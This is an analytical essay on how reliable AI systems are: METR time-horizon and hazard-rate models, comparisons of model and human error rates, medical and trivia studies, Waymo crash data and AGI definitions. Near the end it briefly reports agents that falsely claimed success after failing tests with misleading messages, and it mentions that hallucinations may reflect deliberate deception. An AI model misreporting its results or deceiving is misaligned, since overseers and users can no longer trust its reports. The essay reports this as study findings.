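The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. If three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8^3, or 51%. By the same calculation, the feasible length shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

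| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task if the 50% horizon is 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 26 seconds |

The model explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work as reliably by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's tasks and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

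Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, which is within the margin of error of the 0.32 that the curve implies. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

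People's success declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%), but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. The figures also combine people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks, which would slow the group's decline.

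### The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 METR published a result that seemed to contradict the half-life model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest at the time. Ord's ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model may have become able to do some long tasks without becoming more dependable on shorter ones.

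Much of that gap disappeared when METR revised its tasks and corrected its fit. The first three columns of figures below come from the data that Metavert reports, and the last is 0.322 times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon | Half-life prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 21–105 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 32–132 min | 114 min |
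| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 52–159 min | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 24–109 min | 110 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 27–170 min | 232 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.6–6.7 hours | 5.6 hours |

The prediction for Opus 4.5 now falls inside the interval, so its result alone is weak evidence against a constant hazard. But all six models fall short of their predictions, Opus 4.6 by a factor of more than three. They attempted the same tasks, so a few odd tasks could have affected all of them. Even so, the half-life model probably overstates the length of tasks these agents can complete with 80% success.

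Ord abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a more flexible curve from the study of survival times:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the timescale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that κ was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. If κ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that is 44 minutes, close to the revised estimate of 49 minutes.

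With κ below 1, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so their high-reliability horizons are shorter than predicted. For a model with a five-hour 50% horizon, a κ of 0.6 would put the 99% horizon at about 15 seconds, compared with four minutes under the half-life model's constant hazard.

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

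### Do agents become safer as a task goes on?

Hamilton's result seems to show that an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. That could happen if most mistakes came from misunderstanding the task at the start. But the same pattern would appear if the failure rate stayed constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. The apparent risk of failure is 28% in the first hour but only about 8% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The risk appears to fall because nearly all the successes at long tasks come from the easier half, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

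Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of success against task length can distinguish between these explanations. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced exactly that curve. This is true of all six models in the table above, so Ord's half-life could hold within each task even though it fails for the average.

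Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether its hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two attempts both succeed equals the chance that a single attempt succeeds at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This also holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. Researchers can therefore compare the rate of double successes at one length with the rate of single successes at twice that length.

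Zhao made this comparison with METR's data. For five leading models in the original release, double successes were more common than they could be if the hazard were constant or falling. This suggests that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, whereas Hamilton's curve suggests that it falls. On METR's newer tasks, however, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

The analysis also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which METR's data can't test. Zhao offers another explanation, that human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. This fits GPT-5's results better. Tasks that take people about two hours evidently include some that GPT-5 could nearly always do and others that it could not do at all. An analysis that Zhao cites found that, across METR's data, all of a model's runs on the same task ended the same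 way in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, that would have happened in about 60% of cases.

When someone divides a long job into parts, it matters whether the agent fails at random or lacks an ability the job requires. Suppose a job has ten equal stages and the agent has a 50% chance of completing all of them, so each stage succeeds 93% of the time. If a person checks each stage and the agent can retry a failed one once, the chance of finishing rises to about 96%. That calculation holds only if the failures are random. If the agent lacks the ability to do a particular stage, the person will find the problem early, but a retry will fail too.

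### Objections to the chart

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate is too low to show that a system can do a task. METR replies that 50% is the easiest level to estimate accurately, and that the choice of level barely affects the trend. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

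The reply is a sound defence of the growth rate, but Marcus's point about what the models can do now still stands. If the 80% horizon is always a sixth of the 50% horizon, both will double together, and a user who needs 80% reliability will still be limited to much shorter tasks. For a user who needs 99%, there is no good measurement of either the horizon or its growth.

Other criticism concerns the tasks. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin attacks the use of the chart to suggest that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly complains that people wrongly took the original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The tasks behind the main trend are self-contained software, machine-learning and security work with clear instructions,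 and a program can score them. Most jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can grade.

METR accepts most of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas beyond software, including self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The rate of growth therefore seems to carry over to other kinds of work better than the length of the horizon does.

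Human time is a debatable measure. Ord points out that some puzzles about space and movement take people seconds but defeat models, while a long routine calculation takes people hours and a computer almost no time. METR's contractors also start each task with no knowledge of the project, much like a new employee. If someone who knows the code could do an "eight-hour" task in three hours, an agent that completes it saves that person three hours, not eight. Overestimating human time by the same factor at every task length would leave the doubling time unchanged, but if the factor grew with length, progress would look faster than it is.

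METR's tasks appear to differ greatly from ordinary work. Naam uses company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

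## Can a model's error rate be compared with a person's?

Researchers can compare a model's error rate with a person's on a particular task, but no general human error rate exists for comparison. The result depends on who the people are, what they may look up, whether they may decline to answer, and how the testers chose the questions. Models and people also make different mistakes, so equal error rates can carry very different risks. In a study of 101 practising doctors, leading models working alone scored higher on written medical advice than the doctors, even when the doctors had an AI assistant.

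### Amodei's claim and how to test it

At a press briefing in May 2025, a TechCrunch reporter asked Dario Amodei about hallucination. He said it depends on how you measure it, but he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways, according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. His main point was that hallucination would not stop Anthropic from reaching AGI, which is a separate question. Madhyamam reports that he also argued that people in many professions, including politics and the media, make mistakes.

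*AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (Gülen, 2025) reports an opinion from the briefing but no data. According to Business Today (2025), Amodei told VivaTech, a technology conference, about internal tests in which Claude 3.5 outperformed people on structured factual quizzes, and he defined hallucination as confidently saying something wrong.

By that definition, a quiz score is weak evidence because it measures accuracy, and someone who leaves half the quiz blank will score badly without making any false statements. The invented figures below show how the comparison can change with the measure.

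| Per 100 questions | Model | Cautious specialist | Layperson told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| False | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| Declined | 30 | 65 | 0 |
| False, as a share of answers given | 14% | 14% | 90% |
| False, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 7% | 100% |

The model knows twice as much as the specialist and makes twice as many false statements, so an answer from either is equally likely to be correct. Someone could argue that models hallucinate less than people by comparing the model with the layperson, or that they hallucinate more by comparing it with the specialist.

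A proper test of Amodei's claim would give a random sample of the questions people actually ask to a leading model and to several groups of people, such as ordinary adults and specialists answering in their own fields. The model and the people would have the same access to search, the same option to decline and the same penalty for a wrong answer. Graders who did not know which answers came from the model would count the false statements and rate the harm each could do.

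Leading models would very likely give more correct answers than any one person, because nobody is an expert in every subject. It is much less certain that they would make fewer false statements, because a person who knows nothing about a topic can usually tell and say so.

### Which people, and under what conditions

Researchers who compare models with people often report little about the people. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues examined the evidence for claims that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Important details about the human scores were missing, including how many people took part, how the testers recruited them and how much their scores varied. The researchers in another study claimed that a system had beaten people at classifying images, but they compared it with only one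 person. In *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and also found shortcomings in the methods.

Small groups give very imprecise baselines. Suppose that people's scores on a test typically differ from the average by about 12 points. With five participants, the 95% margin of error on their average is about 15 points either way, so a model that beat them by 10 points might be no better than people in general. With 50 participants, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. A margin can't be calculated from one participant's score.

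Even a large group of people can be the wrong comparison for a model. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) gives the example of a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with doctors on 195 questions from a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be of good or very good quality, compared with 22% of the doctors'. But the doctors were answering strangers online and had little reason to write full replies. The study is therefore much better evidence about forum posts than about what the same doctors would tell a patient in a clinic.

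Tools can matter more than the choice of model. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, a French trivia study, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave two small models a search engine. One model's score rose from 47% to 79% and the other's from 51% to 63%. A person with a search engine would improve too, so comparing a model that can search with people who cannot would mostly measure the value of searching.

Effort is harder to equalise. People get tired and bored, and those paid to take tests online may rush. Cowley and colleagues recommend running a pilot study, checking that participants are paying attention, and asking questions in a random order. They also recommend giving people and machines the same questions, or closely matched ones.

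*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it should state how many people were in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use, or explain why there was no baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from it.

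### What a wrong answer reveals

People sometimes give a wrong answer although they know the right one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains this with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect things to fall.

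Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer. Testers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The second method helped explain why image-recognition programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from similar labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

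Other differences remain when the test is fair. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and networks had the same two options, so neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the gap. Those networks are much older than today's models, but the method still applies.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction to language models. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" may reflect how it takes in text more than what it knows. Many of the human raters' errors on elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam were probably slips, since the raters surely know how to count coffee mugs. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias it calls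 "anthropofabulation". Critics who cite a model's silly mistake as proof that it cannot reason should judge the raters by the same standard.

The distinction matters less to someone choosing between a person and a model for a job. If a tired doctor misreads a chart, the patient is no better off because the doctor would have read it correctly after a night's sleep. To inform that kind of choice, testers should measure performance and give the person and the model the time, tools and workload each would have at work. Firestone's rules are better suited to asking whether people and machines think alike.

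### False memories and misplaced confidence

Psychologists have studied confident false memories since the 1950s with what they now call the Deese-Roediger-McDermott experiment. Participants study a list of words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all related to a word not on the list, in this case "sleep". *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) reports that participants who studied 12-word lists recalled the missing word 40% of the time.

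According to a review, *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, the effect can last for weeks or months, and people are highly confident in their false memories. Warning them about the missing word beforehand makes the mistake less common but does not eliminate it.

A person's error rate, like a language model's, depends on the denominator. In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, participants saw 50 words and recalled an average of 38.7 of them, along with 2.13 of the five missing words. The false-memory rate is 43% as a share of the missing words, but about 5% as a share of all the words they recalled, leaving aside any other mistakes.

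The rate also depends on the lists. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to cause the error and found that they differed greatly in how often they caused it. Some misled at least 60% of participants. A psychologist can therefore raise or lower the human rate by choosing different lists, just as a tester can raise a model's rate by choosing questions that models tend to get wrong. Neither rate measures how often people or models are wrong in ordinary life.

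de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave this test and four other classic experiments to six open models. The human figures in the table come from earlier research.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a related but unseen word was on a list | 70% wrongly say yes | 0–1% for the three larger models |
| Repeat digits in order | 7 digits | more than 50 |
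| Repeat digits in reverse | 5 digits | 11–20 for most models |
| Respond to the middle letter and ignore conflicting ones around it | 93–96% correct | about 40–60% |
| Sort cards by a hidden rule that keeps changing | 70–80% correct | 27–44% |

The models were far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so an average over all five would mean little. The models were also at a disadvantage on the last two tasks, where the researchers did not let them reason step by step because the human versions require fast, automatic responses. The researchers say such reasoning might have improved the results. The models were also fairly small, and current ones could do much better.

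On the memory tasks the model had the advantage, and de Langis and colleagues call that comparison "inherently flawed". The word lists stayed in the conversation, where the model could still read them, while people had to remember them. A person with the lists on the desk would rarely make the mistake of saying that "sleep" was on them. A closer equivalent to human memory is what a model retains from its training, and there models do make things up. The wrong dissertation titles in OpenAI's example were plausible, just as "sleep" would have fitted in with the words on the lists.

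Models also resemble people in being overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

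The effect may simply come from confidence that varies less than accuracy, which will produce it to some degree in anyone, even without vanity or wishful thinking. For example, someone who is 75% confident about everything will be overconfident by 25 points on questions they get right half the time and underconfident by 20 points on questions they get right 95% of the time.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also estimated the probability that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers could check these estimates against official US life tables. With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

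Reasoning models did much better on this test. Over all four margins, five of them averaged 53.5% confidence, and the true probability was 54.2%. The other six models averaged 66.5% confidence, against a true probability of 52.8%. So human-like overconfidence is not a fixed property of language models.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people or models are better calibrated on the same questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models and found that their confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does. That fits the explanation above, because confidence that barely responds to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

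### Why people and models find different questions hard

Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 open models on 8,640 French multiple-choice questions from a website for quiz players. The questions cover 288 topics and are rated beginner, confirmed or expert. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly answered a question about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant.

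Encyclopedias and textbooks often repeat historical facts, and the models averaged 69% on history but only 46% on music. People also pick up facts from television, shops and conversation, and much of that knowledge is too ordinary or recent for many reference works.

The researchers then selected the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. The easy ones included Alan Turing, Microsoft and city nicknames. The hard ones included French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard and the tennis player John McEnroe. Five French-speaking colleagues answered the same questions. The models did better than the people on the easy topics and worse on the hard ones.

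That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the topics were grouped by the models' scores. The models were therefore bound to do well on the first group and badly on the second, while the people's scores played no part in the selection. People and models could have had the same average over all 288 topics and still produced this result. Four of the five participants were French and the fifth was Belgian, which must have helped them on the topics of cheese and comedians.

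Within a topic, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On their weakest topics, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, even on beginner questions. Someone who can answer an expert question about cheese can almost certainly answer a beginner one, because people usually learn the common facts first. A model's score may depend more on the topic than on the difficulty of the question.

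Five people are too few to establish this firmly, as Mosolova and Seddah acknowledge. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading models of late 2026 would probably answer many more of the questions correctly. Averaging over 30 models also hides any single model that did well on a hard topic.

In an older and larger study, published in *Nature* in 2024, Zhou and colleagues reached a related conclusion. They tested several families of models on tasks whose difficulty people had rated. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even across the easiest questions, the larger, more heavily trained models still made mistakes, and people could not reliably spot them. These models also avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible.

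People trust someone who does hard work well to do easier work too. An accountant who handles a complicated tax return correctly can surely add up a column of figures, so an employer can test the accountant on hard work alone. It is unsafe to test a model this way, because even the leading models occasionally fail on Humanity's First Exam.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on realistic professional work. The study, by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, used 100 cases based on messages in which general doctors had asked specialists for advice about a patient. The results cover models up to mid-2026.

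The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, including at least two specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A doctor should recommend any action rated 7 or more, and leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less, which a doctor should avoid, is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a good plan includes a urine test and a standard antibiotic, while recommending opioids for the pain would be an error.

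The main score combines two measures, both of which give more weight to serious errors. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 72%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 75%. The formula penalises imbalance between precision and recall, so a doctor can't score well by making only one safe recommendation.

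The 101 doctors were general physicians practising in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using only conventional resources, two using those plus a chat window with GPT-5.4, and two using anything. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors could not explain the effect of the AI.

Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, and the gap was larger between those who used it and those who did not. But doctors with AI still scored below leading models working alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages per case with the assistant, and they often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, evidently because the doctors and the model missed different things.

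Parts of the design probably favoured the models. Eight language models proposed the possible actions before doctors reviewed them, so a good idea that occurred only to a human participant might earn no credit. The grading program also tended to count an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it. This penalizes a busy doctor who writes briefly more than a model that can quickly produce a page of advice. However, Wu and colleagues told both the doctors and the models to be thorough, and the program's grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another.

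The doctors were also generalists working on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. The result is good evidence that a leading model can write a more complete plan than a generalist in this situation. It doesn't show that models outperform specialists, whose judgement set the standard, or that they would do better with a patient in the room.

### What an error rate leaves out

Wu and colleagues tested models and medical AI tools and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hallucination rate would miss nearly all of these, because a plan can leave out a vital test without containing a false statement.

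**Detection.** A mistake does less damage if someone catches it. Suppose a clerk makes errors on 4% of invoices and a supervisor catches nine in ten of them. Out of 1,000 invoices, four errors get through. If a model makes errors on 2% but the supervisor catches six in ten, eight get through, twice as many as with the clerk, even though the model makes half as many errors.

Models' mistakes can be hard to catch because they often sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers were wrong when the model used strongly confident wording. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was wrong in 11% of such answers in English and 18% in Mandarin. For two Llama models it was 39% and 49%. People often hesitate or sound doubtful when they are unsure, so a listener who relies on those signs will trust these models too much.

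Errors made in what Amodei calls "more surprising ways" are also harder to catch. A supervisor learns from experience which mistakes people make, and looks for those. Few people checking a junior lawyer's work would expect it to cite a court case that does not exist. Experience with a model should help, but a checker who has learned which mistakes one model makes may have to learn them afresh for the next.

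Doctors and lawyers, unlike models, can lose their licences for careless work, which gives them a reason to check it and to admit when they are unsure. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it, although models can't reliably indicate when they are uncertain. A hospital that replaces a doctor's judgement with a model's may therefore make fewer errors but find it harder to establish who is responsible for those that remain.

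**Shared mistakes.** Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 5% chance of not knowing about a dangerous combination of drugs. About 50 of them will miss it, and a patient who asks for a second opinion will probably be safe. Now suppose all 1,000 rely on the same model, which has a 5% chance of lacking this knowledge. The expected number of misses is still 50, but probably either none of them or all 1,000 will miss it, and a second opinion from the same model would not help.

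Different models can share mistakes too. In the French trivia study, all 30 models got the same 362 questions wrong. The average model was right 53% of the time, so if the questions had been equally hard and the models had failed independently, all 30 would have missed a given question less than one time in a billion. Some questions are harder than others, and a few of the official answers may be wrong, but models that learn from similar text will also tend to have similar gaps.

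Combining models from different companies removes some of these errors. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from several developers gave better medical advice than a single developer's models reviewing their own work, though the gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer. One advantage of shared mistakes is that a developer who finds one can correct it for every user at once, which is faster than retraining 1,000 doctors.

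### The comparison of driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars provide an example of a better comparison, although they are not chatbots. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

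This comparison avoids most of the problems above. Both sides drive on public roads, and a mile is the same unit of work for each. The human drivers are not volunteers taking an unfamiliar test. The analysis counts injuries, which matter in themselves, so nobody has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. No tester picked situations that either side finds difficult.

The comparison still has gaps. The company did the analysis itself. It also chooses where its cars drive, so the result applies to those places and conditions. Choosing "comparable" drivers also takes judgement, because some roads are more dangerous than others and many minor human crashes never reach the police. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A city deciding whether to allow the cars should probably include those drivers, since they are on its roads. A careful, sober driver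 deciding whether to take a robotaxi should expect a benefit smaller than 82%.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have only about three in 270 million miles. Given the injury figures, Waymo's cars probably also cause fewer deaths, but testing this directly will take many more miles.

A crash rate also omits failures that don't cause a crash. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not appear in its injury rate. Few human drivers would make these mistakes, and several of Waymo's cars made the same one.

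Language models have no standard unit of use for measuring error rates, as driving has the mile. A chatbot may write a birthday poem in one conversation and advise on a drug dose in the next, so errors per conversation would mix trivial and dangerous mistakes. A model's error rate can be compared with a person's on narrower work where someone already records the outcomes, such as how many prescriptions a pharmacist has to correct or how many tax returns the authorities send back.

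## Do fewer errors mean progress toward general intelligence?

Fewer errors are good evidence of progress toward general intelligence only if the model has become better at many kinds of task. Errors can also fall because the model declines more questions, has better tools or was trained for the test. Researchers disagree about whether a general intelligence has to be reliable at all, partly because they define general intelligence differently.

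### Definitions that require reliability

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, scores AI systems out of 100 against the standard of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, from a leading psychological theory of human cognition and gives each 10 points. Retrieval from long-term memory, one of the ten, has 6 points for producing ideas and words quickly and 4 for not hallucinating. To earn those 4 points, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA without search or other tools. The paper also suggests trick questions, such as one about Napoleon's winning strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

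GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both received 0 of the 4 points for hallucination, while the total score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. By this measure, models made large gains in general intelligence without any progress on hallucination. But the 4 points are all or nothing, so a model that cut its hallucination rate from 60% to 10% would still get 0.

A model that hallucinated constantly could score 96 if it did everything else well. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total can hide such a failure, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed would earn 9 points even if it could remember nothing from one session to the next.

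*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together so that a strength can't make up for a zero. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 scored 67% on fluency and 0% on avoiding hallucination. The ordinary weighted average is 40.2%, and the weighted geometric mean is 0.3%. (A true geometric mean would be exactly 0, so the calculation evidently replaces zeros with a tiny number.)

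Hallucination therefore lowers a model's score by either 4 points or nearly the whole score, depending on which average is used. The geometric mean suits a job in which every part is essential, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence in people. A deaf person would score 0 for auditory processing, and a geometric mean over all ten abilities would wrongly put that person's general intelligence near 0.

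Neither way of averaging measures consistency. Reynolds notes that the framework tests each system once. Several of its pass marks are well below 100%, such as 85% on a memory task and 90% on a test of spatial reasoning, so a system with a full score could still make mistakes regularly. A model that declined every SimpleQA question would earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucination, though it would probably lose points for general knowledge.

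Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and now chairs it, gives consistency a much larger role. "A truly general intelligent system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness," he said in February 2026, as Sharma reported in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. By jaggedness he meant that models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes on elementary maths questions worded in a certain way. He called this inconsistency the biggest obstacle to AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*.

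His reason is that human experts do not typically fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field. They sometimes slip, as the human raters of Humanity's First Exam did, but they rarely make the same slip on every attempt, whereas a model often misses the same easy variant every time. People also make some errors consistently, such as "remembering" a word that was never on a list. So a consistent error does not by itself rule out general intelligence, although one at the core of an expert's own subject would be surprising.

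Hassabis also wants AGI to be creative, and proposes training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. A model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would pass this test, provided someone recognised the right answer. Discovery should therefore be measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and consistency by pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A system could improve greatly on one measure and little on the other.

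In October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, down from his earlier three to five, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He still seems to consider consistency a requirement for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he listed it among the unsolved problems in an April 2026 interview.

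Other definitions involve reliability indirectly. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The definition doesn't mention errors, but a system that an employer had to watch constantly would not be highly autonomous. The Charter's definition could therefore require more reliability in practice than the one in *A Definition of AGI*, which deliberately measures mental abilities rather than the capacity to do jobs.

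### The argument that people err too

Dario Amodei's remark that models probably hallucinate less than people was part of an argument that hallucination need not prevent AGI. He believed that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, according to Gülen. The argument has two premises:

1. People make false statements with confidence.
2. People are generally intelligent.

It follows that a generally intelligent system can confidently make false statements. This holds even if Amodei is wrong about whether models or people make more of them. The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats one absurd answer as proof that a model has no intelligence.

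Amodei's argument shows that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, but it may still require reliability. A person has an ability only if they succeed with some regularity. Someone who scores 25% on a four-option arithmetic test has done no better than guessing and hasn't shown they can do arithmetic, while someone who scores 95% clearly can. Amodei's premises don't establish where between those two levels of reliability general intelligence begins.

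People also have ways of dealing with their mistakes. An accountant whose columns don't balance looks for the error, and a doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague. When agents failed in Lia and Dipta's tests with misleading messages, they probably reported success most of the time. Two workers can have the same error rate even if only one of them is able to notice their own mistakes.

Some hallucinations may not indicate a lack of ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* that they could result from training that rewards confident claims, or even from deliberate deception. A student who bluffs because an exam has no penalty for wrong answers is no less intelligent than one who leaves a blank. Amodei is right to that extent, and a result in mathematics supports him, since hallucination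 did not prevent a model from proving the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is weaker evidence about work in which no program can reject false steps.

### Do strange errors reveal a missing world model?

A world model is an internal representation of how things work that a person or machine can use to predict what will happen next. Someone with a good one knows that a glass will probably break if it falls on concrete, without having seen that glass fall. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both attribute many of language models' errors to the lack of an adequate world model, but they explain the lack differently.

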